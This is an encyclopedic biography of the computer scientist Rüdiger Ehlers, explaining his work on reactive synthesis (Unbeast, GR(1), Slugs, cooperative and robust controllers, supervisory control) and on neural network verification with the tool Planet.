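# Rüdiger Ehlers: a research career in reactive synthesis, from Saarland University to TU Clausthal

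## Reactive synthesis and the doctorate at Saarland University, 2007 to 2013

Rüdiger Ehlers is a German computer scientist and professor of embedded systems at Clausthal University of Technology (TU Clausthal). He works mainly on reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from a formal description of what they must do. AI safety researchers know him for two works from the late 2010s: a verifier for neural networks and, with five co-authors, a method that keeps a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. He gives his posts on TU Clausthal's page *Prof. Dr. Rüdiger Ehlers* as follows:

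- 2007–2012: doctoral student and researcher, Saarland University
- 2012–2013: researcher at Cornell University and the University of California at Berkeley, in ExCAPE, a US National Science Foundation project on computer-aided programming
- 2013–2014: postdoctoral researcher, University of Kassel
- 2014–2019: leader of a junior research group on modelling technical systems, University of Bremen
- since 2019: professor of embedded systems, TU Clausthal

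### What reactive synthesis is

A reactive system, such as a traffic light controller, reads inputs and produces outputs indefinitely. The running example in Ehlers's doctoral thesis, *Symmetric and Efficient Synthesis* (2013), is a coffee maker whose controller reads two bits in every cycle (coffee button, emergency stop) and sets two others (grinder, brewer). Engineers normally write such a controller by hand and then test or verify it. In synthesis, they write only the specification, and an algorithm either computes a controller that satisfies it for all inputs or reports that none exists. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1962, and Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969.

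Most later work states specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula describes one infinite run of the system. The operator G means "always", F "eventually" and X "in the next cycle". If c stands for pressing the coffee button and b for brewing, G(c → F b) requires that brewing eventually follows every press.

A specification is realizable if some system satisfies it for every possible input sequence. A satisfiable specification may not be realizable. For example, with one input r and one output g, the formula G(g ↔ X r) requires the output to always equal the next input. Many runs satisfy it, such as the one in which both bits are always 1, but no controller can guarantee it, because the environment can choose the opposite r after the controller has fixed g. Even G(r ↔ g), which requires the output to always equal the current input, is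 realizable only if the system sees that input before choosing its output.

This is why researchers treat synthesis as a game in which the environment picks inputs and the system picks outputs. In a safety game, the system wins if play never enters a forbidden position. Suppose that after each request the system must serve two clients, each in the same cycle or the next, and never both at once. The position of the game records which clients are still owed a grant. If both are, the system has lost, since it would have to serve them together. The algorithm starts with the set of forbidden positions and keeps adding positions from which the environment can force play into the set, until there are no more to add. Here it adds one position and stops. The starting position is outside the set, so the system wins, and any strategy that stays outside the set is a correct controller.

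Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Ehlers does not find this surprising, because LTL is so concise that for some specifications every correct controller needs a doubly exponential number of states. If nobody gives a tool such specifications, the worst case matters less than it seems to. Researchers have acted on this idea in two ways, and Ehlers pursued both in Saarbrücken. One approach keeps all of LTL and relies on practical specifications having small solutions. The other restricts the specification language until the algorithm becomes efficient.

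The best-known restricted language is generalized reactivity(1), or GR(1), which Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced in 2006. A GR(1) specification has the form

(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ)

The left side holds assumptions about the environment (e), and the right side holds guarantees by the system (s). Both sides have the same three kinds of constraint, which *Spectra* (2019), a paper on a specification language for reactive systems, calls initial, safety and justice constraints. θ restricts the signals' initial values, ρ restricts how signals may change from one cycle to the next, and each J must hold infinitely often. Many practical requirements have this form, and researchers have applied GR(1) to robots, hybrid systems and device drivers. Ehlers's later tool Slugs also works on GR(1) specifications.

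### Symbolic bounded synthesis and Unbeast

Ehlers's first well-known contribution was to synthesis from full LTL. Sven Schewe and Ehlers's doctoral advisor, Bernd Finkbeiner, had published bounded synthesis in 2007. In the extended journal version, *Bounded Synthesis*, they use a general-purpose constraint solver. By 2010 two other tools for full LTL were publicly available: Lily, which enumerated states one by one, and Acacia, which represented them compactly with antichains. Nobody seemed to have tried binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs for Boolean functions that had allowed verification tools to handle far larger systems. Ehlers showed how to make them work in *Symbolic Bounded Synthesis*, a paper for the 2010 conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV).

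The method begins by translating the LTL formula into a universal co-Büchi automaton. Such an automaton reads an infinite sequence of inputs and outputs and may follow many runs at once. It accepts the sequence if every one of these runs visits rejecting states only finitely often. For the requirement that a grant eventually follows every request, two states suffice. The automaton stays in the first, and at each request without an immediate grant it sends an extra run into the second, a rejecting state which that run leaves only when a grant comes. A request that never gets its grant leaves a run stuck there forever. (Relatives of these automata return much later in Ehlers's work, as chains of co-Büchi automata.)

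If a controller with n states satisfies the specification and the automaton has k rejecting states, no run can visit rejecting states more than k·n times. With more visits, some combination of controller state and rejecting state would repeat, and the environment could force the controller to go round that loop forever. The tool may therefore replace "finitely often" with "at most b times" for some number b. This is a safety condition, because any violation shows up after finitely many steps.

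The tool builds a safety game from the automaton and b. Each position records, for every automaton state, whether some run is currently in that state and, if so, the largest number of rejecting visits any such run has made. The system loses once any of these counts exceeds b. A winning strategy for the system is a controller. If none exists, the tool raises b and tries again. This would go on forever for an unrealizable specification, so the tool also searches in parallel for a winning strategy for the environment, and one of the two searches always ends.

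Solving the game means finding the largest set of positions in which, for every input, the system has an output that keeps play inside the set. BDDs allow this computation to handle whole sets of positions at a time. This is necessary because a game for an automaton with |Q| states has roughly (b+1) to the power |Q| positions, according to Ehlers's 2010 talk slides for *Symbolic Bounded Synthesis*. In the same slides, Ehlers warns that "Counters in BDDs are evil!" Counters that depend on each other can make the diagrams blow up, and this game consists almost entirely of such counters.

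Most of the paper is therefore about getting rid of counters. Ehlers splits the specification into safety parts, which need no counters, and the rest. He builds a game for each part and plays the games in parallel. To connect the parts, he adds an artificial output bit that records whether the system has broken a safety guarantee, and the non-safety part requires that this bit never record a violation. He also uses the structure of the automaton to remove counters. Every infinite run eventually stays within one group of mutually reachable states, and if that group contains no rejecting state, one bit per state can replace the counters there.

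He compared a prototype with Lily and Acacia, allowing an hour and 2 GB of memory per problem. On 23 variants of a mutual exclusion problem, the prototype took 19.41 seconds in total, against 54.35 for Lily and 53.71 for Acacia. This is weak evidence for BDDs, though, because the two older tools spent over 40 of those seconds building automata, a step that the splitting speeds up. A scalable version of one of the problems provides better evidence. With six clients, Acacia needed 506.5 seconds and the prototype 4.6, and with seven, Acacia ran out of memory. The prototype solved the problem for 20 clients in 1,909 seconds, although it timed out with 15.

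The paper also includes a new case study, a load balancer that hands jobs to servers, which shows how a synthesis tool can be useful before anyone wants a finished controller. Ehlers adds one requirement at a time and uses the tool to check after each whether the specification is still realizable. It first becomes unrealizable when he requires that every server get work infinitely often, since a server might never report that it is ready. He limits this requirement to servers that are ready infinitely often. When he then requires that the balancer hand out only jobs that exist, the specification becomes unrealizable again, because jobs might never arrive. Assuming a steady supply of jobs does not fix this, because jobs and ready signals might arrive in alternate cycles and never coincide. After several more repairs, including one to a priority rule for the first server, he reaches a realizable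 specification that would have been hard to get right on paper.

Ehlers released the tool as Unbeast in July 2010, free for academic use, and described version 0.6 in *Unbeast*, a paper for the 2011 TACAS conference. The user supplies assumptions and guarantees in an XML file. If the specification is realizable, Unbeast can output a controller as a model for the verification tool NuSMV, or let the user play the environment in a simulation. If it is unrealizable, the user plays the system instead and sees the environment win. The table gives some of the paper's load balancer results, in seconds.

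| Specification | Servers | Acacia, check only | Unbeast, check only | Unbeast, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every server gets work infinitely often (unrealizable) | 3 | 484.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Only servers ready infinitely often get work infinitely often | 4 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Same | 9 | timeout | 386.4 | timeout |
| Final specification | 3 | 660.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Final specification | 5 | timeout | 16.9 | 899.3 |
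| Final specification | 6 | timeout | 1,222.2 | timeout |

Unbeast was faster than Acacia throughout this case study, often by orders of magnitude. The comparison may favor Unbeast, however, because Ehlers designed both the tool and the load balancer. He also ran Acacia only with its default settings, although it has many options, some of them meant for specifications of a different shape. The answers look trustworthy, because those of the two tools always matched and NuSMV found no error in any controller generated for the mutual exclusion problems. In his notes to *Symbolic Bounded Synthesis*, Ehlers corrected an error in the earlier paper that does not affect the comparison, where a faulty script had reported Acacia's memory failures as timeouts.

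The last column of the table shows that writing down a controller can take fifty times as long as deciding that one exists. Ehlers took this as a strong sign that extracting strategies needed more research. Part of the difficulty is fundamental. In another 2010 paper, he proved that finding even an approximately smallest controller in a game of this general kind is NP-hard, for any polynomial quality of approximation.

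### The thesis

The thesis takes up both complaints, poor structure and poor scaling, and devotes one half to each.

Synthesized controllers tend to be hard to understand and have little of the structure a human designer would give them. Because "understandable" is hard to formalize, Ehlers instead imposes a structure that engineers already like. He requires the system to consist of identical copies of one process, all running at the same time. Such a system has no central coordinator and is easier to maintain, but its copies can get stuck by all acting alike, as in the dining philosophers problem. The philosophers sit round a table, and each needs the cutlery on both sides to eat. Because they follow the same deterministic rule, they all reach for the cutlery at the same moment, in the same way, and starve. The usual remedy is to elect a leader first, which takes time and communication.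 Ehlers asks when this step is unnecessary because differences in the inputs already tell the copies apart.

In general, no algorithm can answer this. The proof builds on a 1990 result by Pnueli and Rosner about two different processes, each with a private input and output. Their specification requires each process to print the first two tape contents of a Turing machine when it receives a start signal, and requires the two printouts to stay in step from then on. Neither process can see when the other started. Each has to allow for the other being one step behind, so both must print the machine's entire computation. If the specification also requires the machine to halt, suitable processes exist exactly when it halts, which no algorithm can decide. Ehlers extends the argument to identical processes and shows that it applies even to about the simplest network in which one process reads another's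 output: two copies with one input bit and one output bit each, the first feeding the second. He does this by sending several signals one after another over a single wire and rewriting the specification to match.

The problem becomes decidable for what he calls rotation-symmetric architectures, in which no process reads another's output and every process reads all the inputs, in an order that depends on its place. With three inputs, the first process might read them as x₀, x₁, x₂ and the second as x₁, x₂, x₀. For this class he gives an algorithm that finds a suitable process or reports that none exists, and he proves that its complexity is optimal. The key step is to split the symmetry requirement into two parts. An automaton can check the first part like any other property of infinite sequences, and he handles the second by transforming automata.

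Ehlers tested the approach on specifications he wrote for a distributed traffic light and a rotation sorter, which sorts packets. His prototype combined the symmetric algorithm with the faster methods from the other half of the thesis. Two examples are too few to show how far the approach scales, but they suggest that the decidable class includes systems people might want to build. He and Finkbeiner published the theory in a 2017 conference paper, *Symmetric Synthesis*.

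The second half starts from GR(1) and removes two of its limitations. One is that GR(1) cannot express stability, the requirement that something eventually holds forever (written FG p), such as "after some start-up time, the system never misses a deadline". Ehlers's extension, generalized Rabin(1) synthesis, allows any assumption or guarantee that a deterministic Rabin automaton with one acceptance pair can express. Such a pair consists of a set of states that a run may visit only finitely often and a set from which it must visit at least one state infinitely often, so these automata can express both FG p and GF p.

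Stability matters for robustness, which means behaving sensibly even when the environment violates the assumptions. A plain GR(1) controller may behave arbitrarily after such a violation. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012), a paper on a rival tool, defines a system as robust if it makes infinitely many errors only when the environment does too. Equivalently, if the environment eventually stops making errors, the system must eventually stop as well (FG okᵉ → FG okˢ). Generalized Rabin(1) can express this implication between two stability properties, but GR(1) cannot.

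GR(1) synthesis reduces to a parity game with three colours, which are numbers attached to positions, and the winner depends on which of them recur forever. Generalized Rabin(1) synthesis needs only five colours, however long the specification grows, which keeps the method practical. Ehlers had already argued in *Generalised Rabin(1) synthesis* (2010) that extending the approach further would lose its good algorithmic properties.

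The other limitation is that GR(1) cannot directly express a requirement as simple as "set this output in the second cycle". The engineer has to add outputs that keep track of the cycle and rewrite the requirement around them, which is tedious by hand and slows synthesis down when automated. Ehlers lets users write ordinary LTL instead, provided that each property has an equivalent in ACTL, the part of the branching-time logic CTL (computation tree logic) that can only describe what happens on all possible futures. Monika Maidl had shown in 2000 that the properties expressible in both LTL and ACTL are exactly those that universal very-weak automata can capture. The only loops in these automata are from a state to itself.

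Synthesis from such automata takes exponential time, as GR(1) synthesis does, and again three colours suffice. People had not used these automata because they are awkward to write by hand. Ehlers supplied the missing translation from LTL, which works whenever an equivalent automaton exists. This also gave the first procedure for turning an LTL formula into ACTL whenever that is possible. The class excludes FG p, which CTL cannot express. Generalized Rabin(1) adds exactly this property, and a further chapter of the thesis combines the two approaches.

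Ehlers defended his thesis, *Symmetric and efficient synthesis*, on 2 October 2013, after he had left Saarbrücken for the United States. Finkbeiner was the advisor, according to the library record, and reviewed the thesis together with Roderick Bloem and Moshe Vardi, who both travelled to Saarbrücken for the defence. The German Research Foundation (DFG) had funded almost five years of the work through a research training group on quality guarantees for computer systems and AVACS, a collaborative research centre on the automatic verification of complex systems. In 2014 the German Informatics Society published his German summary of the thesis in *Ausgezeichnete Informatikdissertationen 2013*, its yearly volume of outstanding dissertations (pages 11 to 20, according to dblp).

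## Robot controllers and the tool Slugs, 2012 to 2018

Ehlers left Saarbrücken in 2012 to join ExCAPE (Expeditions in Computer Augmented Program Engineering), a five-year, $10 million project led by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania. According to Penn Today, the researchers wanted to build tools that let a programmer and a computer write a program together. To program a robotic car to park, for example, the programmer would supply the goal and a rough sequence of manoeuvres, and the tool would work out exactly when to start turning. Robotics was one of four areas where they planned to test this approach. Ehlers held his post at two partner universities, working with the roboticist Hadas Kress-Gazit at Cornell and with Sanjit Seshia at Berkeley. The three published a paper in 2014 on specifications that refer to identifiers, such as a client's number.

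Ehlers's work as a postdoc at Kassel (2013 to 2014) had less to do with robots. He and Martin Lange built a tool that approximates, step by step, whether a formula about intervals of time can be satisfied on a finite run.

He moved to Bremen in 2014 to lead the junior research group "Modelling of Technical Systems", with a second affiliation at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The university's programme under the German Excellence Initiative paid for part of the work. He and Keerthi Adabala described a fragment of LTL suited to the very-weak automata from his thesis. He and Francisco Palau Romero worked on simplified models of physical systems for controller synthesis, and on ways to encode constraints for logic solvers. TU Clausthal lists all the resulting papers under 2018.

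Also in 2014, Ehlers co-founded SYNTCOMP, a yearly contest between synthesis tools. He had complained that researchers had little incentive to build efficient, mature tools, and *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016) cites this complaint to explain why the field needed a competition.

### Slugs and the GR(1) game

Roboticists like GR(1) because synthesis takes little computation. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, by Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, describes the original algorithm, which needs a number of symbolic steps quadratic in the number of states. The controllers are correct but can still be poor; for example, a robot may wait for a door to open although another route is free.

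An engineer can improve a controller by adding requirements, but some, like "respond quickly", are hard to state without attaching costs to moves, and costs make the game much harder to solve. Ehlers and Vasumathi Raman therefore proposed changing the algorithm instead of the specification. Their tool Slugs, online since 2013 and presented at CAV in 2016, is a small GR(1) synthesizer that users can modify.

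A position in the game fixes the current value of every input and output. The environment moves first in each cycle, and the safety constraints limit both players' moves. Write a₁, …, aₘ for the conditions that the environment must make true infinitely often, and g₁, …, gₙ for those that the system must. Slugs computes the set W of positions from which the system wins:

W = νZ. ⋀ⱼ μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. EnfPre( (Z′ ∧ gⱼ) ∨ Y′ ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ X′) )

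EnfPre(T) is the set of positions from which the system can force the next move to be in T, whatever inputs the environment picks. A prime marks the moves that lead into a set. The bracket allows moves that meet the goal gⱼ and stay in the winning region Z, moves that get closer to the goal (Y), and moves that wait in a suitable place (X) while aᵢ has not come true. For μ, the algorithm starts with the empty set and adds positions, and for ν, it starts with all positions and removes some. In both cases it stops when the set no longer changes.

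In one example, a robot moves along a corridor of three cells in a row, A, D and B, with a door between D and B. In each cycle the robot sees whether the door is open, then stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. It can pass through the door only when it is open. The only assumption is that the door is open infinitely often, and the only guarantee is that the robot is in B infinitely often.

Z starts as the set of all positions, and Y starts empty. The innermost level keeps the positions from which the robot can either reach B at once or wait for the door. B qualifies because the robot can stay there. D qualifies because the robot can go through if the door is open and wait if it is closed. A does not qualify, because the door might open while the robot is still there, which would satisfy the assumption without the robot making progress. X shrinks to B and D, which become the new Y. The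 next round of the middle level adds A, since the robot can always move from there to D. The outermost level removes nothing, so the robot wins from every position. The order in which the cells were added gives the strategy, which is to go to D, wait for the door to open and go through. Without the assumption, D would never be added, and the robot would win only if it started in B.

The outermost level matters when there are several goals. Suppose the robot must also visit A infinitely often, but the door only works in one direction. The robot cannot get back from B, so the first round removes B from Z. In the second round, reaching B no longer counts as success, so every other position is removed too.

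Slugs applies EnfPre once, whereas the older formula applies it in several places, so a user who wants to allow or forbid certain moves has only one expression to change. The full realizability test takes 23 lines of C++. A plugin is a class that inherits from the main one and overrides part of it. The plugin that discourages needless waiting takes seven lines. Another, for robots that may start anywhere in a building, takes one line, which checks that every starting place is in W. The alternative, an extra input that the controller reads only once, would slow down every BDD operation.

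Better controllers can take longer to compute. In one test, a robot had to visit four regions of different sizes. Slugs took 0.03 seconds to determine that the specification was realizable and another 0.1 seconds to write out a controller with 1,015 states, which sent the robot along needlessly long paths. With a plugin that counts distances, Slugs needed 14.9 seconds more, and the controller had 3,315 states.

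### When assumptions fail

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways in which a specification's reliance on assumptions can go wrong. In the first, the environment breaks an assumption by itself. For example, a flight control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once might stop serving any planes when too many arrive, because its specification is already satisfied once the assumption fails. In the second, the system causes the assumption to fail. The paper compares this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, then keeps the promise by injuring one.

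They wanted a system to be correct, do its best after an assumption fails, keep trying when success depends on luck, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions made about it. They found that every existing approach fell short on at least one of these goals. Ehlers had contributed to several of the approaches they reviewed, including the robust synthesis from his thesis.

His 2014 paper with Ufuk Topcu deals with environments that occasionally violate the safety assumptions in a controller's specification. A controller is k-resilient if it meets its guarantees despite up to k such violations close together, provided that the environment then satisfies the assumptions for long enough to let the controller recover. Ehlers and Topcu rewrite the specification so that an ordinary GR(1) tool finds such a controller. Tolerating violations of one assumption may rule out tolerating violations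 of another, so their method lists all the best trade-offs for the designer.

Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, instead add recovery transitions, which let the robot continue after a violation if it can still reach its goals. For users who do not know what to assume, they have the robot start with a set of candidate assumptions and update it whenever it observes something that contradicts them.

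The two methods differ in how far ahead they plan. A k-resilient robot might take a longer route because the short one leaves no room for error, while a robot with recovery transitions takes the route it would have taken anyway and recovers if it can. Recovery transitions are easier to add to an existing controller but guarantee less. As Bloem and colleagues point out, neither method helps once the environment misbehaves more than the controller can tolerate.

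### Cooperative synthesis

Robot specifications can easily let a controller avoid its goal by making an assumption about the environment fail. Suppose the corridor door, for safety, never moves while the robot is in D. The robot starts in A with the door closed, and the standard algorithm sends it straight to D, where it stays forever. The door can then never open, so the assumption that it will open fails and the robot no longer has to reach B. It would have been better for the robot to wait in A until the door opened.

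Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, found the same behaviour on a grid of 15 by 8 cells. The robot had to patrol between two cells while avoiding a moving obstacle, which might be a person. The assumption was that the obstacle would eventually move away if it and the robot stood next to each other for long. When the obstacle was in a corner, the robot often left its route to trap it there.

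They call a controller cooperative if, at every point of every run, some continuation still satisfies all assumptions. Because the controller is correct, that continuation also satisfies its guarantees. To compute such a controller, they first remove every move that would leave the environment without a legal move. They then add two conditions to the formula for W. From every waiting position, some path must lead closer to the goal, and from every winning position, some path must lead to each of the environment's goals. In the corridor, the first condition rules out standing at the closed door forever. They prove that the new formula finds exactly the positions from which a cooperative strategy exists.

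The method is a Slugs plugin. It increased the time for checking and building a controller from 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for the small grid, and from 27.7 to 464.1 seconds for a maze of 32 by 32 cells with about two million positions. Memory use for the maze nearly tripled, but the theoretical complexity is still singly exponential. In another 2015 paper, the same three researchers solved a version for full LTL with several levels of cooperation, which has doubly exponential complexity.

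A cooperative controller must leave the environment a way to satisfy its assumptions, but that way need not be short or likely. Sometimes even this is impossible, because the environment can reach a position where it can no longer satisfy them, whatever the robot does. For such cases, the proposal is to start with an ordinary controller and switch to a cooperative one as soon as play reaches a position that allows it.

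### Supervisory control

Control engineers had been synthesizing controllers since the 1980s, largely without contact with computer scientists. In supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded, the engineer starts with a plant, a finite automaton that describes everything the machine can physically do. The synthesized controller, called the supervisor, observes events and disables some of them, but it cannot disable uncontrollable events, such as a user pressing a button.

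*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (2016), which Ehlers wrote with Lafortune, Stavros Tripakis and Moshe Vardi, aims to connect the two fields. A shorter version had appeared in 2014, and ExCAPE provided most of the funding. The paper's example is a coffee machine with two recipes. One has one grinding step and two brewing steps, and the other has two grinding steps and three brewing steps. After the first grinding step, the supervisor allows both grinding and brewing and leaves the choice of recipe to the machine, whereas a reactive controller would normally pick one.

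A supervisor has to be safe, and it has to be non-blocking, meaning that the machine can always still finish its task. It should also be maximally permissive, forbidding no more than necessary. If any safe, non-blocking supervisor exists, there is a single most permissive one, because any two can be merged into one that allows whatever either of them allows and is still safe and non-blocking. The paper's main result is an exact translation of this problem into reactive synthesis, extended with a plant and the requirement of maximal permissiveness. The translation covers only the basic case of one supervisor that sees every event.

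GR(1) goals require that something *will* happen again and again, whereas non-blockingness requires only that it *can*. A controller may delay a GR(1) goal for any finite time but not forever, so there may be no most permissive controller. Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025), in *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, avoid this problem by working on a few parts of the plant at a time. For each group of parts, they compute a most permissive controller that only keeps the goal achievable, which is a safety condition. A final controller then ensures that the goal is reached. This method solved problems up to 1,000 times larger than the same tool could handle when it built the whole plant first.

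### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) use Slugs to generate controllers for robots running ROS 2, a common robot software framework, and have flown a quadcopter with them. The title refers to a problem they found with one way of stating that a robot's failed actions eventually succeed when retried. With it, Slugs could produce a formally correct controller that got stuck in a cycle and could never reach its goal.

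They add two checks. Before synthesis, they replace the system's goal with an impossible one and use Slugs to solve the game. If the system still wins, it can only do so by forcing the environment to break an assumption, as the robot at the self-locking door would. After synthesis, a second program searches the finished controller for dead ends and blocks deployment if it finds any. They cite cooperative mission planning as a way to prevent such exploitation during synthesis itself. Their own checks only detect the problem, but they show the engineer where the specification is at fault.

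Kress-Gazit's group still works on robots whose assumptions fail. The 2024 paper *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations* describes a robot that relaxes the broken assumption and then searches for new skills that would let it finish the task. Purely formal searches like this scale badly, so in *INPROVF*, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose the skills and use Slugs to check whether they make the specification realizable. If they don't, the program turns the environment's winning strategy into a short English explanation, and the model tries again, up to five times.

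On a small factory task, the new method took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 for the formal method. On three larger tasks, the formal method never finished within its 3,000-second limit, while the new method succeeded in all but one run. Without the feedback, the new method's overall success rate fell from 97% to 72%. The model was OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, so a current model might need less feedback. The check by Slugs would still be useful with any model, although it assumes that the robot can physically carry out the new skill.

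Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, object that existing methods for robustness give engineers too little say over which guarantees a system gives up when an assumption fails, and they prefer to repair the specification. In their example, an arbiter shares a bus between two devices, assuming that the bus is never locked. When it is locked, an earlier repair method drops this assumption and, with it, the rule against granting access to a locked bus. Every guarantee can stay if the specification instead assumes that the bus is unlocked infinitely often. Their algorithm searches for such repairs, and in all five case studies it found some that kept the original guarantees.

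## Neural network verification and shielded reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2021

AI safety researchers know Ehlers for two works from his years in Bremen. Both deal with systems that learn their behaviour, which usually lack the complete specification that synthesis starts from. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) gives the example of handwritten digits. It is very hard to define the difference between a 2 and a 7 in a way that covers all common handwriting, so engineers train a neural network on examples instead.

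Researchers in formal methods normally aim to verify that a system behaves correctly in all cases. Ehlers considered this unrealistic for learned systems and turned to safety cases. In a safety case, engineers describe a set of conditions under which they know the right output, then check that the network gives it under all of them. The set might contain every image close to a given picture of a 3 or, for a self-driving car, everything that fits an abstract model of an obstacle. Ehlers expected such checks to help with certification and give engineers useful feedback, although inputs outside the chosen sets remain unchecked.

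### Planet

Ehlers was the sole author of the paper, which appeared at ATVA 2017, a conference on automated verification. It presents Planet, a tool for checking safety cases on feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass from input nodes to output nodes without loops. Many nodes only compute a weighted sum of their inputs. A ReLU node outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, and a MaxPool node outputs the largest of its inputs.

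The user gives Planet a network and a set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Planet either finds an input that satisfies the constraints or proves that none exists. To check a safety case, the user describes a violation, for example an image close to the given image of a 3 that the network classifies as a 4. If no input fits this description, the safety case holds.

The ReLU and MaxPool nodes make this hard. A ReLU node has two phases: it either outputs zero or passes its sum on. A MaxPool node has one phase for each input that could be the largest. Once every node's phase is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can settle the question exactly. However, 30 ReLU nodes already have more than a billion combinations of phases, and general-purpose solvers tried too many of them. Reluplex, a tool that Guy Katz and colleagues published in the same year, was far faster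 but did not support MaxPool nodes, which were common in image recognition.

In Planet, a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula, chooses the phases step by step. A linear program tests each partial choice. For this, it needs a linear description of the nodes that have no phase yet. If a ReLU node's input sum c lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output d satisfies

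d ≥ 0,  d ≥ c,  d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The three constraints form a linear relaxation. They enclose a triangle that contains every pair of c and d the node can produce, and some it cannot. For example, if l = −1, u = 3 and c = 1, the node outputs 1, but the linear program may use any d from 1 to 3 · 2/4 = 1.5. MaxPool nodes get similar constraints. For two nonnegative inputs c₁ and c₂, the output must be at least as large as each input and at most c₁ + c₂.

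If the linear program has no solution even with this extra freedom, the real network has none either, and Planet can discard the partial choice. If it has a solution, that solution may not hold for the real network, so the search continues. Once all phases are fixed, any solution found also holds for the real network.

The triangle gets smaller as l and u get closer together. Planet computes its first bounds by passing the input ranges through the network. It then tightens them by using linear programs to find the smallest and largest value of each node, and repeats this with the tighter bounds. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the benefit with a toy example. Two ReLU nodes a and b receive the sums s and −s, where s lies between −4 and 4, and the network outputs −a − b. The goal is to prove that the output is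 always above −5. The input ranges alone allow both nodes to reach 4, so they only guarantee an output of at least −8. The relaxation adds a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2, so a + b is at most 4. The output is therefore at least −4, and Planet can prove the property without search.

When a search is necessary, Planet shortens it in two main ways. One is to learn from failures. If a partial choice of 50 phases turns out to be impossible, often only a few of them cause the conflict, so forbidding the full combination excludes few other choices. To find a smaller conflicting set, Planet lets the linear program violate the phase constraints and minimizes the total violation. It makes the most heavily violated constraint strict and repeats this until no solution remains. The strict constraints cannot all hold together, so Planet forbids that combination. The resulting rule, called a conflict clause,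 is much shorter than one listing all 50 phases and excludes many more choices.

Planet also works out which phases follow from those already chosen. Suppose two ReLU nodes feed a MaxPool node, the first with an output between 0 and 1.5 and the second with an output between 0.1 and 2. If the solver sets the first node's output to zero, the MaxPool node must pass on the second's. Planet finds such implied phases by passing bounds through the network, which is much faster than solving a linear program.

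### How well Planet worked

Ehlers first tested Planet on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. For 100 examples, he searched for the largest margin by which all six inputs could change without changing the prediction. This gave 500 verification problems, each with a time limit of one hour. The logic solver Yices and the commercial optimizer Gurobi were too slow to be practical on their own. Both improved greatly when Ehlers gave them Planet's linear constraints, and Gurobi then beat Planet on most problems. This suggests that the constraints matter more than Planet's specialized search, but the comparison is inconclusive because Planet spent most of its time in a free linear programming library that was less optimized than Gurobi.

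He also trained a 1,341-node network that recognized handwritten digits with 95.05% accuracy. The table lists his queries about the network. The noise tests left pixels near the edge of the image unchanged.

| Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Can noise of up to ±8% per pixel turn a certain 3 into a 4? | No | 1 min 47 s |
| Can noise of up to ±12% do so? | Unknown | Timeout after 4 h |
| Can noise do so if it differs by at most 5% between neighbouring pixels? | No | 9 min 2 s |
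| Does some image score higher as a 2 than as any other digit, by at least 20? | Yes | 4 min 25 s |
| By at least 30? | Yes | 32 min 35 s |
| By at least 35? | Unknown | Timeout after 4 h |
| By at least 50? | No | 4 min 41 s |

The noise results are proofs about every possible noise pattern of the given kind, which testing could not provide. But each proof covers only one image and one wrong digit. Planet calculates with rounded numbers, so its proofs are not completely reliable, although its answers never differed from those of Yices, which calculates exactly.

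Ehlers called the approach "quite fragile" on difficult problems. He had simplified a standard digit-recognition network for the test because finding a single bound in the original took more than 30 minutes.

### What later verifiers kept

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues showed that Planet and Reluplex are both forms of branch and bound, a general method that splits a problem into smaller parts and discards each part for which a bound rules out a violation. They could therefore compare the tools component by component and combine the best components.

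Bunel and colleagues kept Planet's relaxation, which is tighter than the one in Reluplex. For the ReLU node above, Reluplex would allow outputs up to 3 instead of 1.5. Some of their methods also kept Planet's splitting on phases. Planet had no rule for choosing the next node to split, and the 2020 paper adds a quick estimate of which split would improve the bound most. Planet also refines its bounds with linear programs only before the search, while the new methods do so again after a split. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input ranges instead of the phases worked well. The improvements made verification up to almost 100 times faster, but Bunel and colleagues still considered existing methods far from able to handle realistic networks.

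Neural network verification now has a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. According to VNN-COMP's *Advancing Neural Network Verification*, the competition began in 2019 and has had more than 50 participants and 100 benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on the sixth edition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organizers scheduled the seventh for July 2026 in Lisbon, alongside CAV.

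### Learning within a permissive strategy

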